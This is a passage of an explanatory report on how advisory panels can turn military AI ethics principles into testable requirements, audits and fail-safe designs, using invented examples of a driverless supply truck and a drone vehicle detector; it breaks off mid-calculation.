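# Technical advisory bodies for military AI: turning ethical principles into testable requirements, audits and fail-safe design

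## Principles, requirements and tests in military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, predicting when an engine will fail or driving a truck. The US Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of it by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. One of them, Maven, dates from 2017 and picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look.

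Between 2019 and 2022 the United States, NATO and the United Kingdom each drew up ethical principles for military AI. A principle is a broad statement of a ministry's obligations, such as "AI systems must be reliable", with no measure attached. Engineers cannot build to such a statement and testers cannot fail a system against it, so both need requirements that a given system either meets or misses. Each requirement specifies a measure, a threshold, the conditions that apply and a way of checking. Writing requirements takes technical knowledge that ministers and generals seldom have. Advisory bodies, which give decision-makers expert judgement but do not make the decisions, can supply that knowledge.

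### What the principles contain

The American set came first, in October 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* proposed five aims, each with a one-word label. People should exercise appropriate judgement over AI systems and remain responsible for their outcomes (responsible). The Department of Defense should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people (equitable). Its technical experts should understand how the systems work, and the methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit (traceable). Each system should have an explicit, well-defined domain of use, and its safety, security and robustness within that domain should be tested throughout its service life (reliable). A system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism should be able to disengage or deactivate one that behaves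 in unintended ways (governable).

The department adopted the five principles in February 2020, with edits that appear in its announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. It removed "outcomes" from the list of things for which people remain responsible, and changed "avoid" bias to "minimize" bias and "robustness" to "effectiveness". The last change matters for testing because the two properties need different trials. An effective camera system finds the vehicles it is meant to find, but it is robust only if it still finds them in smoke or when an enemy has painted them to confuse it.

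NATO followed in 2021 with six principles, two of which, on reliability and governability, stay close to the American wording. A year later the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) set out five of its own, starting with the effects of AI on every person it touches, including the targets of military action. Sorted by idea, the three sets line up like this:

| Idea | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | NATO, 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 |
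|---|---|---|---|
| People answer for the system | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| People can understand and check it | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| It works dependably in its intended use | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| It does not carry unintended bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| People can stop it | Governable | Governability | Within responsibility, as human control |
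| It obeys the law | Assumed as a foundation | Lawfulness | Assumed as a foundation |
| Its effects on people count | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

Four ideas appear under their own heading in every column, so a system built for one ally will face much the same demands from another. But the agreement is partly only in wording. The Board, for example, wanted some systems to be deliberately biased so that they target enemy combatants more successfully and spare civilians. "Minimise bias" therefore means little until someone specifies which errors count and against whom.

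The United States is now pushing for speed in military AI alongside its ethical principles. A January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, listed testing, evaluation and certification among areas with "blockers" to eliminate. It also set up a monthly board with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The memo's rationale is that military AI is a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Nine months later, GAO still described the department's Responsible AI programme as the means of implementing its ethical principles. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, highlighted officials' admission in the GAO review that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

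The Board partly answered the case for speed from the start. It held that the level of assurance should depend on the mission, and that perhaps none is needed where no life, well-being or property is at risk. How much testing a system needs in wartime is debatable, but vague requirements are harder to defend on grounds of speed, because the builder and tester then discover only at the end that they understood them differently.

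### Why nobody can fail a test of "governable"

Suppose an army buys a driverless supply truck that follows a convoy, and an operator in the vehicle behind can order it to stop. Under the wording the Department of Defense adopted, the truck is governable only if it can "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and people can switch it off when it behaves in ways nobody intended.

Two testers can correctly apply the same principle to a truck and reach opposite results. One presses the stop button on a dry track and passes the truck because it halts. The other jams the radio link and fails the truck because it rolls on for eleven seconds. The principle doesn't specify how fast the truck must stop, how often it may fail to stop, or under what radio and surface conditions. Its clause about unintended consequences is even harder to test because nobody can list all such consequences in advance.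 Even after a thousand successful trials, a critic could object that the important case had not yet been tested.

"Reliable" comes closer to a testable requirement because it calls for a defined use and for testing within that use, but it still lacks a numerical threshold. A detector that is right nine times in ten might be excellent for sorting satellite images but unacceptable for choosing targets.

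Governments have defended this looseness as deliberate. The Board based its use of "appropriate" in "appropriate levels of judgment" on an explanation that US diplomats gave at United Nations weapons talks in 2016. They said that no single standard fits every system, because the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon's function, its controls, how close civilians are and the mission. But Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said the word is "open to a lot of interpretations" and worried that the principles were partly "ethics-washing", in an Associated Press interview carried by The Washington Times (2020).

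The diplomats have a point that a principle covering both payroll software and missile defence cannot set a single numerical requirement. But each system still needs its own, and Suchman's objection stands until it has one. Policy directives such as Britain's JSP 936, on AI in defence, and America's 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, fill some of the gap between principles and requirements. Internationally the gap is wide. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) surveyed efforts inside and outside the United Nations and concluded that the specifics of implementation are "consistently missing from the picture". In its revised AI strategy, NATO nevertheless expects allied test facilities to determine whether an application can be used in accordance with the six principles, which they can do only after somebody has translated those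 principles into testable requirements.

### The parts of a requirement

Here is one possible translation of "governable" for the truck, with figures invented for illustration:

*When the operator sends a stop command, the truck shall come to rest within 4 seconds in at least 99% of attempts. Instrumented track trials shall demonstrate this with 95% confidence, on wet and dry gravel, by day and night, at speeds up to 30 km/h, with up to one radio message in five lost.*

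The function is stopping on command, the measure is the time from command to standstill, and the threshold is 4 seconds, met 99% of the time. Without the percentage, readers could disagree about whether one late stop fails a truck or one on-time stop is enough to pass it.

People most often leave out the confidence level, which states how strong the evidence must be, as distinct from how well the truck must perform. A truck that stops in time on only 74% of occasions would still pass ten trials in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05. Ten trials without a failure therefore support a claim of 74% reliability at 95% confidence, which is far short of 99%.

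Testers use the conditions in a requirement to decide which situations to test, and commanders use them to judge when they can rely on the system. If the requirement left out lost radio messages, the manufacturer could run every trial beside the transmitter, where few messages would be lost. The parties should also agree which method of checking counts before they see the results, because a simulation, a track trial and an inspection of the design can each give a different answer.

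A requirement can have all its parts and still be wrong. A truck travelling at 30 km/h that takes one second to react and three more to brake evenly covers about 21 metres before it stops. If soldiers in the convoy routinely walk 15 metres ahead of it, the truck can pass every trial and still hit one of them.

### Terms for checking and for failing

Engineers call the two sides of that distinction *verification* and *validation*. Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements, as when a track crew times the truck's stops. Validation is checking that those requirements serve the real use, as when an infantry platoon drives with the truck for a week and reports that 21 metres is too long. The Pentagon's test guidance makes a related division between developmental testing, which engineers run while a system takes shape, and operational testing, in which its users operate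 it under realistic conditions. Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The department's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work, such as terrain, weather, sensors and types of object. The truck's ODD includes gravel at up to 30 km/h but not snow. The Board conceded that defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult" for software that keeps learning in service.

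*Hazard analysis* is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and for their causes. A team working on the truck would look for anything that could keep it moving after a stop command, such as jamming, a frozen computer or worn brakes.

A *learned perception system*, such as the military's Maven, recognises objects in sensor data using rules fitted to examples during training rather than written by a programmer. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, by Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which a submarine's periscope software cannot clearly classify a fishing boat as "military" or "civilian". A heat map of the pixels that influenced the result shows that a harpoon on the boat raised the "military" score. No line of code mentions harpoons, so inspecting the code would not have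 revealed the fault. *Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use, can also cause errors. For example, a ship classifier trained on summer images of the Baltic may do badly among Arctic ice. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

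In an *audit*, someone outside the project examines what a system did and why its owners judged it fit. After a false alarm at a base gate, an auditor would want the camera image, the software version and the test report behind the system's approval. *Auditability* means leaving enough records and access for such an examination. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some learned systems are hard to explain and asks for the ability to audit "either the systems or their outputs", to the satisfaction of whoever is formally accountable. Auditing a system is quite different from auditing its outputs, since an audit of outputs alone could have counted the misclassified fishing boats without finding the harpoon.

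In the American principle, *traceability* refers to understanding and documentation in general. Engineers use the word more narrowly, for the ability to follow each requirement to the part that fulfils it and the test that checks it, and back. If the truck's radio is replaced, the army can use these links to find which stopping trials to repeat.

A *fail-safe* design is one in which a failure leads to a *safe state*, the condition that does the least harm. For example, a truck might brake by itself whenever its radio has received no signal for one second. Choosing the safe state takes military knowledge as well as engineering, since a truck that halts in an ambush blocks the road for everyone behind it.

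### Lawful, ethical and as specified

Discussions of military AI often treat three separate questions as one: whether a use is lawful, whether it is ethical, and whether the system does what its makers specified. All three apply, for example, to a camera system that picks out armoured vehicles for air strikes.

Lawyers and commanders are responsible for judging lawfulness. The UK Ministry of Defence puts every new weapon through a legal review, named after Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Engineers supply evidence for that review. For example, how often a weapon's camera mistakes a bus for a personnel carrier bears directly on distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. But tests on a range cannot establish whether a particular strike is proportionate,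 because that depends on the civilian harm and military advantage a commander expects at that moment.

Whether a country should use the camera, even where the law allows it, is an ethical and political question on which engineers have no special authority. In the ministry's view, it may be unethical to field a system whose harm to people outweighs its benefits, and also to decline to use a beneficial one.

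Engineers can answer the remaining question, whether the camera meets its specification, as far as the evidence allows, but their answer does not settle the other two. A detector with an excellent score can still be used in an unlawful attack, and a legal review that clears a weapon in principle does not prove that its software works in fog. The distinction matters in practice because the US Department of War has ordered "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts and wants models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military applications. That order restricts the ethical limits a supplier can impose, but it does not help a truck meet a requirement to stop in 4 seconds.

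### From principle to monitoring

For the truck, the starting principle is that people must be able to stop it. Hazard analysis finds that jamming could block the stop command while soldiers are on the road ahead. The requirements are therefore that the truck stops on command and brakes on its own if it loses the link. Testers run the trials, and auditors then check that the test truck had the same software as the trucks for delivery and that all bad runs were reported.

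Next, a named official decides whether to approve the system and accept the remaining risk. The decision is usually based on an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Jin and Kapusta (2025) have proposed an AI assurance framework to the Pentagon, intended to help it field systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. After approval, the army monitors the trucks in service, logging each stop and how long it took. The engineers return to the hazard analysis after a software update or a posting to a country with snow.

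## Setting up the advisory body: mandate, members and access

Someone has to write the supply truck's stopping requirement, review the trial results and tell the approving official whether the evidence is good enough. A programme office can do some of this itself, but it also has a delivery date to meet and a product to defend. Defence ministries have therefore turned to panels of experts, with mixed results. How well a panel works depends heavily on choices the ministry makes when setting it up: what the members may ask for, who they are, who pays them, which classified material they see, whether their advice is published, and whether anyone has to respond to it.

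### Ten projects and a short-staffed office

The October 2026 review by GAO gives some idea of how much a ministry achieves on its own. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten components of the US Department of Defense (military services and defence agencies) about one AI project each. EconoTimes (2026) reported the answers in *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's "tenets" of responsible AI, the six priority areas it set in 2021 for applying its ethical principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Nine of the ten components, however, had set up an oversight committee or started to.

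GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, and it cautioned that they cannot show how widespread the findings are among the department's 378 or more uses of AI. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 12% and 74% (the 95% confidence interval). The answers also predate the January 2026 push for speed. A project that answered "no" may still have a good requirement for detection rate that nobody linked to a tenet. Still, some project offices had evidently not made the link five years after the department adopted its principles.

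The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026, the department's records showed that 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 implementation plan were unfinished. The division's parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, had also moved down a level in August 2025, and its head now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

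The department has an internal forum where components can bring such problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, but it held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), drawing on the GAO review, reported that as a result, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get practices from other components while it built its own governance structure. The council had no charter setting its duties or how often it should meet, so the lapse broke no rule. GAO recommended that the department write a charter and address the staffing shortage, and the department agreed to both.

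### What outside experts have delivered

The clearest result came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of technology executives, academics and former officials that advises the US defence secretary. The defence department adopted the Board's five principles within four months. The Board achieved less on testing. It told the department to define reliability benchmarks and strengthen its test techniques, but set no benchmark itself.

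The British panel lasted for years and produced little that a tester could use. The Ministry of Defence founded its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to provide advice, scrutiny and challenge, but gave it no power to make decisions. Its outside members included professors of ethics and computer science, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the director of Article 36, a group that campaigns on the harm weapons do to civilians. The panel met eleven times between March 2021 and December 2025. Officials had first planned quarterly meetings, which would have made twenty. The eleven meetings lasted about two hours each, some 22 hours in total, and presentations took up a good part of that time.

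The panel's early meetings helped shape the five British principles of 2022, but progress then slowed. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, obtained the papers of the first five meetings under freedom of information law and published them in 2023 with a scathing commentary. Thirty months after the panel first discussed principles, the ministry still had no framework for applying them, although the officials chairing the panel had repeatedly called for a focus on implementation. One member said there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". Drone Wars UK blamed the ministry for the slow progress and thought the members were keen.

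That criticism is now partly out of date. In November 2024 the ministry published its directive on AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), and it has given its staff preliminary guidance, including a template for a model card, which is a short standard description of a model and its limits. By then it had also appointed 18 senior officers for responsible AI, one for each defence organisation. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* of September 2024 describe a toolkit designed by scientists at Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. Project teams use it to score ethical risks and refer the high ones to senior officials and ethics experts.

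It is harder to say how much credit the panel deserves for this. It had commented on earlier drafts and ideas, but when members met in May 2024, the ministry had already issued the directive internally. Officials asked for advice on putting it into practice "rather than taking feedback on the text", according to that month's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). In February 2025 the panel discussed a technical gap. Existing benchmarks were not yet effective for testing a range of performances, and defence needed its own tests for people and machines working together, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2025). Judging by those minutes, nobody at the meeting took on writing such tests.

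The panel did not meet again for almost ten months. By then a reorganisation had left it without a confirmed future chair, and members asked to meet more often, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for December. The ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Meanwhile, ministers have exempted a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development from standard financial and procedural controls.

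NATO gave its Data and AI Review Board the most concrete task. The alliance set up the board to put its six principles into practice, and in 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI that companies and ministries could use to check projects against those principles. NATO expected the standard by the end of that year. Almost three years after the deadline, the board has not issued it, as far as the public record shows. NATO may have circulated a version among its members, but that would be of little help to a small firm trying to build to the standard.

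The boards found principles easier to produce than tests. A group of busy people can agree on five sentences in a few meetings, but a usable standard needs staff, test data and access to real projects, which panel members don't automatically get.

### What the body may ask for

Ministries find it simplest to let a panel comment on whatever officials put in front of it. This keeps the discussion on questions that somebody has to decide, and it spares project teams requests for paperwork. The British panel worked this way. Under the terms of reference published by the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's own AI policy unit supplied the briefings and evidence and kept the minutes, and members could receive their papers as little as 48 hours before a meeting. *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (Drone Wars UK, 2023) reports that Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher on the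 panel, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that members had so far received drafts and given feedback on them.

Experts in that position can improve a draft, but they will struggle to find a fault that no official has noticed or wants to raise.

In September 2023 the panel came closer to real systems when a government ethics centre reported on workshops with three project teams, working on surveillance, command and control, and predicting where the forces would redeploy their personnel. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that members found real cases helpful for understanding how the ministry was applying its principles, and that some thought workshops guarded against "ethics washing" better than checklists alone. But the members received a briefing about the projects, and an expert needs more than that to judge whether the truck stops in time. The expert needs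 the log of every stopping trial, the software version the truck was running and the test crew's reasons for discarding any runs. A summary usually leaves out the discarded runs, which may be the ones where something went wrong.

The panel could have a limited right to demand such records. It could request specified records about a named system and receive them within a set time, and a senior official who wanted to refuse would have to do so in writing. This would meet most of the reasonable objections to a general right, which are that suppliers worry about trade secrets, engineers lose days assembling files, and a panel with a grievance can overwhelm a project with requests. A body that advises on tests seems to need at least this much access.

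The mandate should also allow either side in a dispute to ask the body what a system can do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over the company's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The surveillance question was about law and values, but part of the weapons dispute was technical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous use. That claim could be right for one weapon and wrong for another, and a trial could check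 it once both sides had agreed on the weapon, the targets, the surroundings and a tolerable error rate. They had no such agreed test. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the litigation was about other matters, including whether the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, which the majority accepted. A technical panel could have designed the trial, though it could not have decided who gets to set limits on a model's use.

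### Who sits on it

*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024), by Taddeo, Alexander Blanchard and Christopher Thomas, contains the fullest proposal for a different sort of body: an independent ethics board with members from several professions and interests. The board would use a three-step method to interpret a ministry's principles for each stage of a system's life and say how to balance them.

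One reason not to leave this work to practitioners alone is that, as Taddeo warned the Lords committee, they might be tempted to turn principles into "simple operational measures" and overlook that principles sometimes conflict. An organisation that wants a system in service also has an interest in interpreting its own principles leniently.

Her warning applies to the truck too. "Stop within 4 seconds" is a simple operational measure, but somebody had to choose the time limit. Harder braking protects a soldier walking ahead, but it may tip the load or leave the vehicle behind no time to react. An engineer can work out how these risks vary with the stopping time, but that doesn't entitle the engineer to decide which risks the army should accept. An ethicist may see that the choice is a moral one but not know what the brakes can do. A board for this truck would therefore need a braking or software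 engineer, a statistician who designs trials, a specialist in how people use machines, a lawyer, and someone who has driven in convoys. Somebody should also speak for the civilians who share the road.

The British panel had much of that variety but little independence. The ministry chose the members by invitation, and one of its most senior civil servants was to chair the panel. An insider as chair gave members a direct route to ministers, because the terms of reference also made the chair responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics policy. But it also made the panel's standing depend on the chair's interest. Drone Wars UK noted that the job passed from the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, to progressively more junior officials during the first five meetings, and took this as a sign of waning commitment.

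The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the same government, has a civilian panel with a different arrangement. Its Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met in March 2026, with an independent chair and 14 external members. Ministers and senior officials attend the meetings, so the panel has independent leadership and direct contact with the people it needs to persuade. It is too early to judge what the panel has produced, and it does not deal with secret weapons, but nothing about the arrangement seems specific to civilian work.

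### Who pays the members

People who know enough about military AI to be useful have usually worked for a defence company, a defence ministry or a university department funded by one of them. The British panel had trouble being open about these ties. Under its terms of reference, members were expected to disclose conflicts of interest, and the ministry promised to publish them. Yet according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022), when members discussed their future role in July 2022, they broadly preferred to remain a "community of expertise", partly because formal policy powers would require them to declare interests in companies. In May 2024 officials still had to contact members to compile the list of conflicts.

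Two members had close ties to the ministry they advised. David Whetham, a professor of military ethics, led a King's College London team that won a competitive contract from Dstl for a set of cards that teach AI developers about ethics, and he presented the project to his fellow panel members. The minutes record this openly and there is no suggestion of impropriety, but he was advising a ministry that was also his team's client. Taddeo, one of the main advocates of an independent board, has also depended in part on the ministry's money. She held a Dstl ethics fellowship, and the method for interpreting principles that she presented to the panel in April 2023 came out of research that Dstl had commissioned.

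The field is so small that a rule against any tie would leave almost nobody to appoint. A ministry can do more by deciding which ties matter. Members should not advise on a system that their employer sells or on a method they are under contract to develop. Money for their pay and staff should come from a budget that no project manager controls, such as the ministry's central funds or, better, parliament's. Volunteers cost less and may feel freer to speak their minds, but few can spare the week it takes to read a test report properly.

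Fixed terms also help. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin, the new US defence secretary, removed the members of the department's advisory boards, including the Defense Innovation Board, while he reviewed whether the department needed the boards. A minister is entitled to choose new advisers, but members who can lose their seats at any moment have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, and a standard that takes three years to write will not be finished if everyone writing it leaves.

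### What classified material it sees

The usual objection to outsiders is that they lack security clearance and have no operational experience. They would work from sanitised summaries and recommend thresholds that make sense in a laboratory but not in combat. Clearing them takes time, and each additional person who knows a weapon's weaknesses could leak them.

The objection is sound for people without clearance. The truck's requirement assumes that the radio loses up to one message in five. Whether that is realistic depends on how well an enemy can jam the radio, and an army is likely to keep its best estimate of that secret. An uncleared expert could check that the requirement has a measure, a threshold and a confidence level, but not whether its conditions resemble those the truck will face in war.

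Outsiders can be given clearance. In 1990 the US House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford, who chaired the group, had advised the government on defence for decades. John Foster had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They had access to classified designs and to the weapons laboratories' calculations.

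An unclassified version of their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, came out that December. New three-dimensional computer models had shown that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed. The panel called for wider use of three safety features, each of which an inspector can check for in a given warhead: electrical systems that keep stray current away from the detonators, explosives much harder to set off in a crash or fire, and plutonium cores that can withstand burning fuel.

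When Congress restricted nuclear testing in 1992, it still let the laboratories carry out a limited number of tests to add the same three features. Other factors also contributed to the changes of those years. The Air Force had taken one worrying missile, the SRAM-A, off its alert bombers in June 1990, six months before the panel's report, and many older weapons were retired because the Cold War ended. Even so, three people with a narrow question and full access had given Congress a list it could write into law within two years.

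The precedent has limits. A warhead design stays the same for decades, whereas a supplier may update the truck's software every month, so a single report would soon be out of date. The three physicists were also trusted insiders, and Congress probably could not have obtained the same access for a critic of nuclear weapons. A ministry that copies the Drell panel gains depth but loses the breadth that Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas want.

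One compromise is to clear a core of three to five members to see all classified material, and to let a wider board see only the unclassified requirements and the core's conclusions. The drawback is that the wider board has to take some facts on trust, though electing the core from its own members would let it choose whom to trust.

The half of the objection about operational knowledge is easier to answer, because serving officers can sit on the board or brief it. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) included two lieutenant generals. For the truck, a sergeant who has run convoys would probably be more useful.

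### Whether the advice is published

Officials speak more freely about unfinished plans when those plans won't be made public, and publishing a list of a weapon's faults helps an enemy. For such reasons, the British ministry at first kept the panel's minutes unpublished, though subject to freedom of information requests, and barred outside members from disclosing its discussions. In the 2022 record that the ministry released, rows of plus signs replace most of the start of the discussion on implementing the principles.

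Members disliked the secrecy, and Taddeo told the Lords committee that they raised transparency whenever they met. In September 2023 the ministry agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings, and by May 2024 it was doing so routinely. The minutes are bland in places, but without them outsiders would not know that the panel had gone almost ten months without meeting or that officials had not asked for comments on the directive's text.

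More practically, publication could also help allies reuse each other's work. The Defense Innovation Board published its five principles with the reasoning behind them, and two years later NATO adopted a set that includes a counterpart to each. In the same way, one ally could apply a well-written requirement for another ally's truck to its own.

Most of the information that needs protecting is in the specific figures. A ministry can publish a requirement that its driverless trucks stop within a set time under a set level of jamming, and that a test show this with a set level of confidence, while keeping the jamming level in a classified annex. Suppliers and critics can then debate whether the requirement covers the right things. The panel should also be free to say publicly that it has given advice and whether the ministry took it. Otherwise, officials can cite the panel's existence as reassurance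 while ignoring its advice.

### Whether anyone must answer

No one was required to respond to the British panel. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show that in October 2021 its members discussed whether an independent board could take on assurance within defence. The following summer, however, they concluded that staying informal would protect their independence and allow open discussion. Their reasoning has some merit, because a group that shares responsibility for a decision starts to bargain over it, and in a democracy elected ministers should answer for the weapons their forces use.

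Taddeo told the Lords that she wanted other boards, with a different remit, to have "a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations". Some weapons safety boards can already withhold approval. A veto gets attention, but whoever holds one becomes a decision-maker and needs the staff, legal standing and round-the-clock availability for that role. A veto may also be weaker than it appears. In the United States, the waiver board created by the January 2026 memo could remove a veto at its next meeting if that veto rests only on departmental policy.

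Requiring officials to reply to each recommendation is a middle course between letting them ignore the advisory body and giving it a veto. GAO works roughly this way. It cannot force the Department of Defense to act, but it publishes each recommendation with the department's response and marks it "open" until it confirms that the department has acted. The results are modest. According to GAO, the department partly accepted an earlier recommendation to set a timetable for defining its AI workforce, sent a plan in August 2024 and had provided nothing further by September 2025. A duty to reply does not guarantee action, but it leaves a dated public record of who agreed to what, which GAO could use in October 2026 when it asked Congress to consider stepping in.

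Speed is the main argument against even this much. In May 2024 British officials asked the panel how to handle urgent purchases for operations, when commanders may want an AI system within weeks. Members disagreed. Some saw the urgent process as a useful blueprint for buying in general. Another view was that hurried testing leaves a system's predictability poorly measured, and that better explanations of its behaviour might have to compensate. Others doubted that anyone should sacrifice reliability for speed at all. With only a couple of hours a quarter, the panel could not have reviewed an urgent purchase itself. A standing group that already has its clearances and knows the ministry's test reports could give a view in days, which is a reason to set it up before an emergency.

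A charter for such a group might contain a passage like this one, with invented time limits:

*The panel may request any test record, software history or incident report for a system on the ministry's register. The programme office shall supply it within ten working days, or a director general shall refuse in writing. If the panel advises against approval, the approving official may overrule it after giving written reasons to the panel and to parliament's defence committee. In an urgent case the panel shall advise within five days, and the official may give the reasons up to thirty days after the decision.*

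Under these terms, an official who needs the truck at the front tomorrow can send it, even if the panel thinks ten trials on a dry track prove very little. A month later, the official has to explain to the committee why ten trials were enough.

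## Turning a principle into a requirement

Reading an ethical principle may not change what an engineer does. In a 2018 experiment, software developers and students worked through a series of ethical dilemmas. There was no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had seen a professional code of ethics and those who had not. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas cite this result in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024) to argue that principles need a method for applying them.

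The truck's 4-second stop is the kind of statement such a method should produce. A team can get there from a principle in seven steps:

1. Describe the intended use and the ODD.
2. List the people the system could harm.
3. Run the hazard analysis.
4. Derive at least one requirement from each hazard.
5. Set a measure and a threshold.
6. Name the check.
7. Record what the team traded away.

Suppose the principle is "reliable" and the system is an object detector for a surveillance drone. The detector marks armoured vehicles in the drone's video, and an analyst checks each mark before reporting a vehicle to headquarters. The performance figures in this example are invented.

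### From the use to the hazards

The description should specify the detector's intended and excluded uses. Software that helps an analyst notice vehicles needs different requirements from software that selects targets, even if the code is identical. The operational design domain (ODD) might be limited to daylight, heights between 500 and 1,500 metres, visibility of at least 5 km, snow-free farmland and villages, and one camera model.

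The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is probably the fullest public attempt by a defence ministry to turn principles into working rules. The directive warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD or guarantee that it will make no errors inside it. Projects must therefore define the operating context, explain it to operators and to the people who own the risk, and limit what the system can do by place, time or function. The army could disable the detector outside a mapped area or after sunset, or have it built without any ability to mark people.

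This step is much harder for agentic AI than for a detector with one camera and one task. Agentic AI is software that plans and carries out a task over many steps, often by calling on other programs. A planning assistant that searches databases and drafts orders has no equivalent of "daylight, 500 to 1,500 metres". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies three assumptions that hold less well for such systems: that testers can specify the inputs, limit the system's behaviour, and know in advance which other systems it will connect to. Its proposed remedies include a bounded "mission envelope" and constraints that a computer can enforce.

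For the second step, JSP 936 requires the team to identify everyone who uses the system or is affected by it, including the targets of military action, and to assess the impact on each group in every mode of operation. It also gives a checklist of eight considerations, from physical safety to access to food. Food is relevant to a drone camera because a tractor with a trailer can look like a military vehicle from 1,000 metres up, and a village loses its harvest if its tractors are destroyed. The list of people affected by the detector would include farmers, bus passengers, ambulance crews, friendly soldiers in similar vehicles, and soldiers whom an enemy vehicle could attack if the detector missed it.

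Hazard analysis then identifies ways these people could be harmed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) defines a system requirement as what the system should do, mainly through its effects on its surroundings, and locates hazards in the interaction between the requirements and those surroundings. For example, a detector that marks every long, box-shaped vehicle would work well on a training range where all such vehicles are armoured, but it would mark buses on a public road.

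Some hazards are easier to miss because the detector does nothing unusual. If the picture freezes, no marks appear, and the analyst may conclude that the road is empty. If most alerts turn out to be false, the analyst may start dismissing them without looking. JSP 936 requires projects to refer any new hazard introduced by AI to the safety engineers for the whole system, who may have a better remedy than retraining the detector. For example, an on-screen clock showing the age of the picture would deal with much of the risk from a frozen picture.

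### Why "95% accurate" fails

A contract might require a drone's armoured-vehicle detector to be 95% accurate. Suppose the drone films 1,000 objects, of which 10 are armoured vehicles. A detector that never marks anything is right about the other 990, so it is 99% accurate and meets the requirement.

The contract should instead set two rates. The detection rate is the share of armoured vehicles that the detector marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it marks by mistake. With 95% detection and 2% false alarms, which sounds respectable, the hour's alerts work out like this:

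- Real alerts: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 2% of 990 = 19.8
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

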